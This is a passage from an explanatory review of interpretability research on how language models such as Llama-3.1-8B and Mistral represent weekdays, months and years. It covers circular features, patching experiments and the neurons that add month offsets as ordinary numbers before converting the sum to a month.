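1. Collect the vectors at that token from all 49 prompts and use PCA to reduce each one to five numbers. Without this step, a probe with thousands of inputs and only 49 examples could fit a circle to almost anything.
2. Train a linear probe to turn the five numbers into a point on a circle of radius 1. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the target for day $\alpha$ is $(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$.
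3. Build a new vector that has the target day's position on the circle and is otherwise the average of all the prompts' vectors.
4. Put the new vector in place of the original, let the model finish, and compare the logits of the old and new answers.

If $\bar{x}$ is the average vector, $W$ the matrix that extracts the five principal components, $P$ the probe and $c'$ the target point, the new vector is

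$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{T}P^{+}\left(c' - PW\bar{x}\right).$$

$P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns a change in the two circle coordinates back into a change in the five components. (The paper prints the last term as $\bar{x}$ alone, but the average has to be reduced to two coordinates before it can be subtracted from $c'$.)

To move Monday to Thursday, we replace Monday's point, (1, 0), with Thursday's, (−0.90, 0.43). Suppose the probe maps the average vector to (0.05, −0.02), an invented value. Subtracting this from Thursday's point gives (−0.95, 0.45). We add the corresponding vector to the average vector, and the probe maps the result to (−0.90, 0.43). If the model uses the circle, it should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with Saturday instead of Wednesday.

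This is a demanding test because the researchers supplied only the label "Thursday", and nothing in the new vector comes from a real prompt about that day. Averaging also removes other traces of Monday from that position, so the model can't use a second copy there.

The researchers tried every other starting day for each weekday question (294 edits) and every other starting month for each month question (1,584 edits). They scored each edit as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative score means the new answer has the higher logit.

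### Where the edit works

In early layers, moving the point had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a real prompt about the target day or month. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, even though the circle lies within those components. The five-component edit left the rest of the vector unchanged, and information about the original day in that part probably reduced the edit's effect.

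The effect of editing the day's token faded at around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Later edits to the day's token don't change that copy.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used a simpler edit, adding the difference between two months' average vectors. At the starting month's token, this changed the models' preferences in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. At the last token, where they used averages for the predicted months, the edit worked in roughly the last third. Edits to the offset word, such as "four", also worked in the earlier layers. An offset word isn't a possible answer, so the early edits can't have worked just by making a month's name more likely.

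Haim and McNamee also changed the direction of the whole vector while keeping its length. This worked at the last token in late layers but did little at the month's token in any layer. The weak effect at the month's token is hard to reconcile with Engels and colleagues' success in replacing the whole vector in early layers, because the new direction came from the average for the target month. Changing only the length had no clear effect anywhere.

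### Using the plane from the sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues trained the probe in their main experiment to find a circle in prompts about calendar arithmetic, which raises a concern about the experiment. They therefore repeated the weekday test in Mistral using the plane their sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text. They still had to fit the positions of the days within this plane, but they did not use the calendar questions to choose the plane.

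In layer 8, the average score was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the original method. These scores correspond to the new answer being about 7 times and 13 times as probable as the old one. But the autoencoder's plane worked better in nearby layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32, while the original method's probe scored 0.029, which means it did not make the new answer more probable than the old one. Mistral therefore seems to use the circle found in general text to answer these questions.

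### Points between the days

Engels and colleagues also placed the weekday at points that no normal prompt would produce. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer for each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle, and moving a point outward at the same angle usually left it unchanged.

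A map of top answers can't show whether the model treats the circle as continuous, because the top answer has to switch somewhere between Monday and Tuesday whether the probabilities change gradually or suddenly.

The researchers' evidence for continuity was that "very early", "very late", "morning" and "evening" shift a weekday's vector slightly toward its neighbours. But they only measured the vectors' positions and didn't test whether these shifts affected the model's output.

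Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They moved the weekday's point on the circle up to halfway toward its neighbour and estimated the hour the model would predict. The average change was less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Equally large edits along a direction outside the circle, one that separates "early" from "late", moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model evidently represents the time of day in a usable form, but not as a position between two weekdays.

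They also moved the weekday around the ring in small, equal steps at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The model's output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. To measure this, they calculated how strongly a small movement along the ring affects the vector at a late layer:

| Model | Sensitivity between days, relative to sensitivity at the days |
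|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 |

On calendar arithmetic questions, the ratio for Llama was 3.56. A model with this pattern treats most positions near Monday as Monday, which fits the seven separate clusters the researchers found in web text. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes such insensitive regions. Changes in the scores of the weekday names also contribute to the pattern, but a weaker version persists without them.

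### Steering along a curve of answers

Another experiment appears to support a continuous circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of prompts such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The model has largely worked out its answer by that layer, so the points on their curve represent answers rather than the days in the prompts.

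They used 49 weekday questions and 84 month questions, with offsets from one to seven. For each correct answer, they averaged the vectors from all questions with that answer, then drew a smooth closed curve through the averages in a 64-dimensional space. To steer the model's answer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the vector with 50 successive points along the curve and recorded the model's output at each point. They compared this with steering along a straight line between the same two averages.

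Moving the point along the curve shifted probability through the days in order, from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday. Moving it in a straight line tended to make probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, because the line cuts through the inside of the loop.

To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far each steered output strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

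$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is zero when they are identical. The table gives the accumulated distance along each path, averaged over pairs of days or months.

| Path | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Along a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 |

Some of the gap between steering along the curve and steering along the line could come from a difference in method. The researchers changed only the 64 chosen dimensions of each prompt's vector when steering along the curve, but replaced the whole vector when steering along the line.

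They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent toward the curve. Their fit to the curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve at that layer affects the model's output.

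In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, with offsets of up to 20 days, the averages formed a series of rings, one for each range of offsets. Steering around the rings for offsets up to 15 still moved the model's answer through the weekdays in order, but the model became less certain as the offsets grew.

Other methods can find useful paths without averages labelled by answer, and these paths are sometimes better than the curve through the averages. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to map Llama-3.1-8B's activations so that distances on the map match differences between the model's outputs. The resulting paths reached the intended answer and stayed closer to normal outputs than the earlier methods did, 12 times closer for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months. They strayed further on letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

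The ring of answers also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, in a small replication with the same kind of weekday prompts. The average vectors at layer 20 of 26 formed a closed loop in calendar order, but the gaps between neighbouring days varied from 5% to 25% of the loop. The corresponding ring of output probabilities was more regular, with gaps of 10% to 18%. The replication checked these shapes but didn't steer the model along them.

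The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues found are compatible with the sudden ones that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2. A late edit passes through only a few more layers, so a gradual change in the vector leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the logits. An early edit passes through many more layers, which can push an in-between point toward one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results on the same arithmetic questions. Edits to the weekday's token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time through layer 14 and never by layer 22. Edits at the last token never worked before layer 18 but reached 83% by layer 31.

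### What an edit to the starting day can show

Engels and colleagues' experiments establish that the circle at the weekday's token carries which day the prompt named, and that later layers use this information to answer. They don't show how the model gets from the starting day to the answer. After the edit from Monday to Thursday, three quite different methods would all give Saturday:

| Method | How it finds two days after Thursday |
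|---|---|
| Rotation | turns Thursday's point two-sevenths of the way around the circle |
| Ordinary addition | reads the point as 4, adds 2, and converts 6 to Saturday |
| Stored table | retrieves the entry for "Thursday" and "two" |

Each method uses the starting day, so each would give a new answer if that day changed. The sudden transitions Gupta and colleagues reported don't rule out rotation either, because the model could first select one of the seven days and then rotate from there.

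Engels and colleagues suggest that Mistral's later MLPs may use rotation, as small networks trained on modular addition do. They took the activations on the last token at layer 25 and subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the offset separately. What remained formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. Rotation would produce a circle like this, but so would finding the answer another way and then representing it on the usual circle of weekdays.

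In Llama-3.1-8B, the order in which the answer and the circle of answers appear favours the second possibility. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the starting day's token across the layers, but couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The answer is already present at that token after layer 18, where the model adds the two inputs as ordinary numbers. However, they looked for the circle only within the top five principal components. Engels and colleagues had found no obvious circle of answers in Mistral's top components until they subtracted the effects of the starting day and offset, so a probe could miss a circle that is present. Intervening at the last token while the model is combining the two inputs would be a stronger test.

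## How does a model work out which month is six months after August?

Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, rather than rotating August's point around the circle of months. It does this addition with the same neurons it uses for "6+8=", and then converts 14 to February.

### Two routes to February

Rotation represents the months as points on a circle, 30 degrees apart. August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees, and moving forward six months adds 180 degrees, which gives 420. Because a full turn is 360 degrees, 420 degrees is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February. The model therefore doesn't have to subtract 12 when the count passes December.

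Small networks do learn to calculate this way. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, showing it only 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised these first and began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data. By then it represented each number by sines and cosines, which it combined according to these identities:

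$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

August is at 240°, which has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Six months is a turn of 180°, which has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities combine these into a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. On a circle of months, February would score 1, January and March 0.87, and August −1.

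On a single circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the answer itself. The network uses five circles at once, each with a different frequency, which sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. The scores add up at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

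*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which uses 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12) as an example, calls this method the clock algorithm. It also reports that similar networks often learn a different method, the pizza algorithm, which uses the average of the two angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one method that combines several approximate remainders. But all these networks learned only modular addition, and a language model might solve the problem differently.

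If a model rotates around a circle of months, six months after August and one month after January both come out at 60 degrees, the position of February, whereas ordinary addition gives 14 for the first and 2 for the second. A circle has no starting point, so rotating past December should cause no extra errors. A model that adds needs a further step to convert sums above 12 into months, and that step can fail.

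### Where the model combines the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues tested questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with plain sums such as "6+8=". The offsets went up to twice the length of each cycle, or twenty-four months for the month questions.

The researchers first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For weekdays, the offset arrives there at layer 15. When they patched that position from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered Saturday, which is two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. The starting day arrives a few layers later, when the offset is already in the vector, so patching the whole vector replaces both and can't isolate the day.

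To separate them, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, DAS is a form of activation patching in a new set of coordinates, chosen so that one group of coordinates holds one variable. For the starting month, it works like this:

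1. Take two questions, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April". If only the starting month moved from the first to the second, the answer should be December, two months after October.
2. Choose a few directions in the residual stream. Replace the second question's values along those directions with the first question's values, and leave the rest of the vector alone.
3. Adjust the directions by training, without changing the model, until the patched model gives the expected answers.
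4. Test the directions on new pairs of questions. The share of expected answers is the interchange accuracy.

If $h_o$ is the vector for the question that receives the patch, $h_c$ the vector for the other question, and the columns of $R$ are the learned directions, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^T h_c - R^T h_o\right).$$

The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on 512 others, using only questions that the model normally answers correctly. For months and weekdays, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough. The table gives the interchange accuracy just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

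| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the interchange accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. The model has combined the month with the offset, and patching can now transfer the answer instead. This happens at the same layer in all four tasks. In plain addition, the two numbers are harder to separate even before the MLP, perhaps because the model has already partly merged them.

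These results show where the model combines its inputs, but DAS can't show how the model represents the answer there. The training only requires the final output to be February, so the learned directions could hold "February" or the sum "14". A similar problem arose in the paper that introduced DAS, where the directions for entailment between words predicted the network's behaviour perfectly but could be split into parts that identified the individual words.

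The circle of answers becomes detectable only several layers later, which is evidence against rotation. But failing to find a circle earlier is weaker evidence than finding the sum 14.

### Moving a sum from one prompt to another

If the model computes 14 for the August question, that 14 should be interchangeable with the one it computes for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between the two kinds of prompt at layer 18, using the directions DAS had found for both tasks.

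The researchers first patched vectors from addition prompts into month questions. The sum "6+8=" mentions no month, but the model patched with its vector answered February. Across many sums, the patched model gave the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly. For weekday and hour questions, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Then they patched in the other direction, putting the vector from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patch never made the model more likely to name a month.

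Two months after January and twelve months after March are both March, but the first question produced 3 and the second produced 15. If Llama had rotated the months around a 12-step circle, both answers would have been at 90 degrees, and the patch couldn't have recovered two different sums. This is the best evidence that Llama adds the numbers before converting the sum to a month.

The evidence is less clear for weekdays. The patches from weekdays into addition gave sums that were consistently four too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, steering worked best when Saturday was treated as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days, but they suggest that it has no settled numbering because weekdays, unlike months, have no standard one.

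### One number, several angles

The next question is what form the 14 takes inside the model. Feucht and colleagues looked for Fourier features, pairs of directions that encode a number as an angle. With period $T$, the angle for the number $n$ is

$$\theta_T = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T},$$

and it returns to its starting point every time $n$ grows by $T$. The researchers trained probes on plain sums to predict the sine and cosine of this angle, for every period up to 150. They focused on periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which the probes could recover well. The table shows how these periods encode 14.

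| Period | Remainder of 14 | Angle | Other numbers with the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | 4, 24, 34, 44 |
| 20 | 14 | 252° | 34, 54, 74, 94 |
| 50 | 14 | 100.8° | 64, 114, 164 |
| 100 | 14 | 50.4° | 114, 214, 314 |

These periods suit decimal numbers, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24. Yet the same probes find them in questions about weekdays, months and hours. Earlier work on successor heads had suggested this, since probes could read the last digit of a month's number more easily than its remainder after division by 12.

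The table also explains why 114 sometimes appeared instead of 14. Every period divides 100, so the two numbers have the same angle on all six circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums never get that large.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the interpretability company whose researchers took part in the study, works through 6 + 8 on the separate circles:

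- On the circle of 2, both numbers are 0, and 0 + 0 = 0.
- On the circle of 5, they are 1 and 3, and 1 + 3 = 4.
- On the circle of 10, they are 6 and 8, and 6 + 8 = 14, which becomes 4.

Llama does these small sums in parallel and never carries a digit from one column to the next. In this sense it uses rotation, but on circles that suit decimal numbers rather than the circle of months.

The circle of 100 could identify every calendar sum by itself. Goodfire suggests that the model also needs the smaller circles because large ones are imprecise, though it calls the question open. On the circle of 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of 2. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that handle the circle of 2, probability moved to neighbouring months with the wrong parity, which supports this explanation.

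The researchers also used the probes trained on plain addition to steer the model's answers. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. Averaged over many prompts, this worked for all four tasks, even though the probes' training included no calendar questions.

But the researchers had to make the angles' vectors ten times their natural length, and the results varied between prompts. Steering worked well on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues infer that these features alone may not override what the later layers compute. Vectors that long could also have effects that normal activations don't, so the steering is weaker evidence than the patches between prompts, which used activations at their natural size.

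### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues searched the layer 18 MLP for those whose output vectors lie largely within the directions that DAS had found for the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, passed their threshold for plain addition. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

A neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at a particular period, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons have period 2, six have period 5, 18 have periods of 10, 20 or 50, and two have period 100. The two with period 100 matter only for plain addition.

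Neurons in Llama's MLPs differ from those in GPT-2 because each one takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. If $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two input vectors, $d$ its fixed output vector and SiLU a standard nonlinear function, the neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d$$

to the residual stream. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mostly use one reading for the starting hour and the other for the offset. For example, the first reading of neuron 8887 responds to hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The second responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six or eleven hours. The neuron is therefore especially active for six hours after 15:00, where the sum is 21 and its remainder is also 1.

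Each of the six neurons with period 5 pushes the vector in its own direction on the circle of 5, and the sum of these pushes points roughly to the right remainder. Similarly, GPT-2's year circuit compares two years through the summed outputs of its neurons, not through any single neuron. Llama's neurons have the added advantage that they can multiply, which helps because the identities for adding angles use products of sines and cosines.

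The researchers set the activations of these 28 neurons to zero to test whether the model needs them. In a separate test, they kept the 28 and set all the other neurons in the layer 18 MLP to zero. The calendar results here cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in that MLP | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
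| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

So these neurons account for most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution. But the rest of the model was still running in both tests, and the 28 neurons could not answer the questions alone. Accuracy without them stayed well above guessing, so other parts of the model can supply some of the answers. The drop from 95% to 86% on addition came mainly from sums of two large numbers. The threshold probably excluded some neurons with large periods.

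The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. Removing them lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% on questions about a birthday a given number of months away, and from 41% to 22% on questions about a deadline some days away.

### Errors after December

Feucht and colleagues found a large difference for Llama between questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as four months after November, and questions that don't, such as four months after January. If Llama rotated around a circle of months, both would be equally easy.

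| Task | No wrap-around | All questions with wrap-around | One wrap-around | Two wrap-arounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

Llama answered every month question correctly if the sum was 12 or less. Its accuracy was lower when the answer was in the next calendar year, and lower still when it was in the year after that.

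These errors could come from the addition or from the conversion to a month. To find out which, the researchers took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and patched their vectors into addition prompts. In 63% of these patches, the model produced the right sum. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it computed 30 but then failed to name June. This is close to the success rate for month questions in general, so the addition appears to be about as reliable when the final answer is wrong as when it is right.

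The patches from addition into month questions support the same conclusion. They also worked less well as the sum grew, and the errors closely matched those the model makes in ordinary month questions. The patched sum came from a plain addition prompt, which the model nearly always answers correctly, so the later conversion is the likely cause of the errors.

Like the models that Engels and colleagues tested, Llama did worse on plain remainders, such as "(8 + 6) mod 12", than on calendar questions, even when the sums were in the same range. So it probably doesn't use a general skill at modular arithmetic to convert sums to months. It might store a link from each sum to its month, with weaker links for larger sums, which are probably rarer in text. But when the model gets large sums wrong, it tends to be off by a consistent number of months, which fits a faulty rule better than missing links.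 Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how the conversion works.

The size of the problem also depends on the prompt. Llama 3 8B missed only one of Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions, more than half of which wrap around, though their test compared only the scores the model gave to month names. On questions with offsets of up to twelve months, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% correctly with Feucht and colleagues' main wording, but only 19% when the question was about a pregnant woman's due date. The 55% describes one model and one prompt, so it shouldn't be taken as a general limit on wrap-around.

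### Between two circles

The evidence for addition is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which moving a weekday or month around its circle changed the answer. Those edits changed the input to the calculation before it reached the last token, where the neurons in layer 18 use August as they would use the number 8. An edit that turns August into September changes the 8 to a 9, so the final answer changes from February to March.

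Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, steered the circle of answers, which forms after the addition. The circles before and after the addition therefore both affect the answer, but the addition itself uses numbers.

This explanation applies to Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues did much of their work on Mistral 7B, but no comparable experiment shows whether Mistral also adds at the last token. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

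### Addition in other models

Other language models represent numbers in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a few circles and a straight line describe each model's number vectors well:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^T.$$

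The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. With one circle, the numbers would lie along a helix, like the thread of a screw. The full version has four circles, each turning at a different rate.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the right number's vector. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix, which keeps only nine values, raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

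Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They suspect that the middle step uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they couldn't isolate it. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to that model's multiplying neurons. The work on layer 18 fills part of this gap by showing how such neurons combine two numbers at each period.

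*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models learn similar periodic representations of numbers, but that these can differ in function. So finding a circle of 10 in another model would not show that the model uses it to add months.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also reuses addition for dates. Anthropic researchers studied it in 2025 with the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a kind of transcoder and traces the computation through this replacement. The results describe the original model only as well as the replacement imitates it, so the researchers checked important steps by intervening on the features they found.

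The replacement model computes 36 + 59 along two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which differs from the two paths they had traced.

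The same feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activates when Claude predicts the year in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, even though the citation contains no explicit addition. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

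Claude and Llama thus both apply addition to dates even when the prompt contains no arithmetic notation. Tracing Claude also suggests how a model can compute a number without giving it as the answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push Claude toward answering 9, but features that detect the multiplication cause it to use the 9 as an intermediate step. Llama must do something similar to compute 14 and answer February.

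### A procedure or a set of rules

The adding neurons in Llama can look like a general procedure if we consider them together, or like a collection of rules if we consider them one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues would expect rules, because they matched 91% of the most important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B to simple patterns in the numbers. They think Fourier features are only part of the mechanism, since models also use other patterns.

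Several of the 28 neurons fit this description. Neuron 8887 responds to particular remainders after division by 5. Of the two neurons for odd and even numbers, one activates when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other only when two even numbers give an even sum. These rules apply to particular cases, and there are few cases to cover, because addition involves only 25 pairs of remainders on the circle of 5 and four on the circle of 2.

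The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron with period 100 can respond positively to about 50 consecutive sums. Over the small sums in calendar questions, that would look like a rule for a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues kept about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues examined one layer and selected neurons by where they write their output. Their count of 28 doesn't mean that Llama adds with only 28 neurons.

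As a group, however, the neurons behave much more like a procedure. They handle months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers with the same periods, and none of them is specific to August or to six months. Together they account for most of what that MLP contributes to 10,000 different sums. A procedure can also contain small tables. People who add on paper have memorised the sums of single digits, and their method is general because it combines those sums in the same way for every number.

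Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, give further evidence that models reuse such neurons. They wrote the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found that each of three Llama 3 models uses a core set of neurons for all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The necessary neurons were present in both attempts, so the failures came from how strongly those neurons were active.

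Llama's method for converting the sum to a month is much less general than its addition. If it subtracted 12 as many times as needed, it should give June for 30 as reliably as it gives February for 14, but its accuracy falls by more than half when 12 must be subtracted twice instead of once. Llama's limits in calendar arithmetic come mostly from converting a correct sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues tested only forward steps, not questions like which month is four months before July or how many months separate July from September. Both questions need subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B are unique to that operation. Llama may therefore need different neurons to count backward through the calendar.

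## When a date can be read from a model's activations, does the model use it?

Patching experiments show that when Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, it uses August's place in the year. For whole years and full dates, much of the evidence comes from probes, which can read information that a model doesn't use. For example, GPT-2 small's activations represent start years in order, but removing the directions that show this order hardly affects the model's choice of end year.

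Researchers have since tested larger models with interventions, and the results seem to conflict. Editing a model's internal representation of a person's birth year changes its answers, but removing the directions that a probe uses to read a calendar date barely affects how well a model counts days.

### Reading years from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for the names of people and other entities associated with a date. The probes could estimate the year even though it wasn't in the prompt.

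Researchers usually score such probes by $R^2$. If $y_i$ is the true year for name $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average year, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average year scores 0.

A probe can score well even if it recovers only a rough date. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that GloVe word vectors, which are learned from co-occurrence alone, predict when historical figures died with an $R^2$ of 0.50. But knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later would give 0.80, and knowing the century would give almost 1. Within a century, the predicted order is nearly random, with a correlation of 0.05. A probe that only distinguishes eras would therefore help little in deciding which of two people from the same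 century died first.

Probes of language models can also fail on finer questions. *Concept Incongruence* (2025), which studies how models play historical characters, tested whether probes could predict from Llama's activations if a person was alive in a given year. It used 60 reference years, from 30 years before each person's death to 30 years after. The probes found no reliable representation of the year of death.

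### Shifting a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested whether changing the year represented in a model's activations changes its answer. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded its activation vector at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the network.

To find directions related to birth year, they used partial least squares (PLS). Unlike PCA, PLS picks the directions along which vectors vary most closely with a chosen quantity, in this case the birth year the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Seven PLS directions predicted that year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. When they shuffled the years among the people, PLS found nothing useful.

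They then moved the vectors for 100 other people along one direction at a time. If $h$ is the original vector, $u$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \alpha u.$$

They made the same edit in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, so that the model couldn't easily undo it. The table shows how the answer changed with the strength of the edit for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The strengths are scaled to run from −1 to 1.

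| Strength of the edit | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First PLS direction | 1815 | 1619 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 |
| Fifth PLS direction | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 |

Positive edits made the stated year later, and negative edits made it earlier. Across the 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that every stronger edit gave a later year. This is better evidence that the model uses the date than a probe's score is, because the researchers predicted which way the answer would move.

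However, the edits were imprecise. The answer tends to stay the same over a range of edit strengths and then jump by decades, so this method could not make Popper's stated birth year exactly ten years later. Moving a person along the birth-year direction also shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. A model might reasonably infer a later death from a later birth, but the edits also changed less related properties. Over all the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53.

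Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for "small" and "large", which it turns into years, populations or heights depending on the question. The birth-year edits may therefore work partly by pushing the model toward larger numbers in general.

### Comparing two birth years

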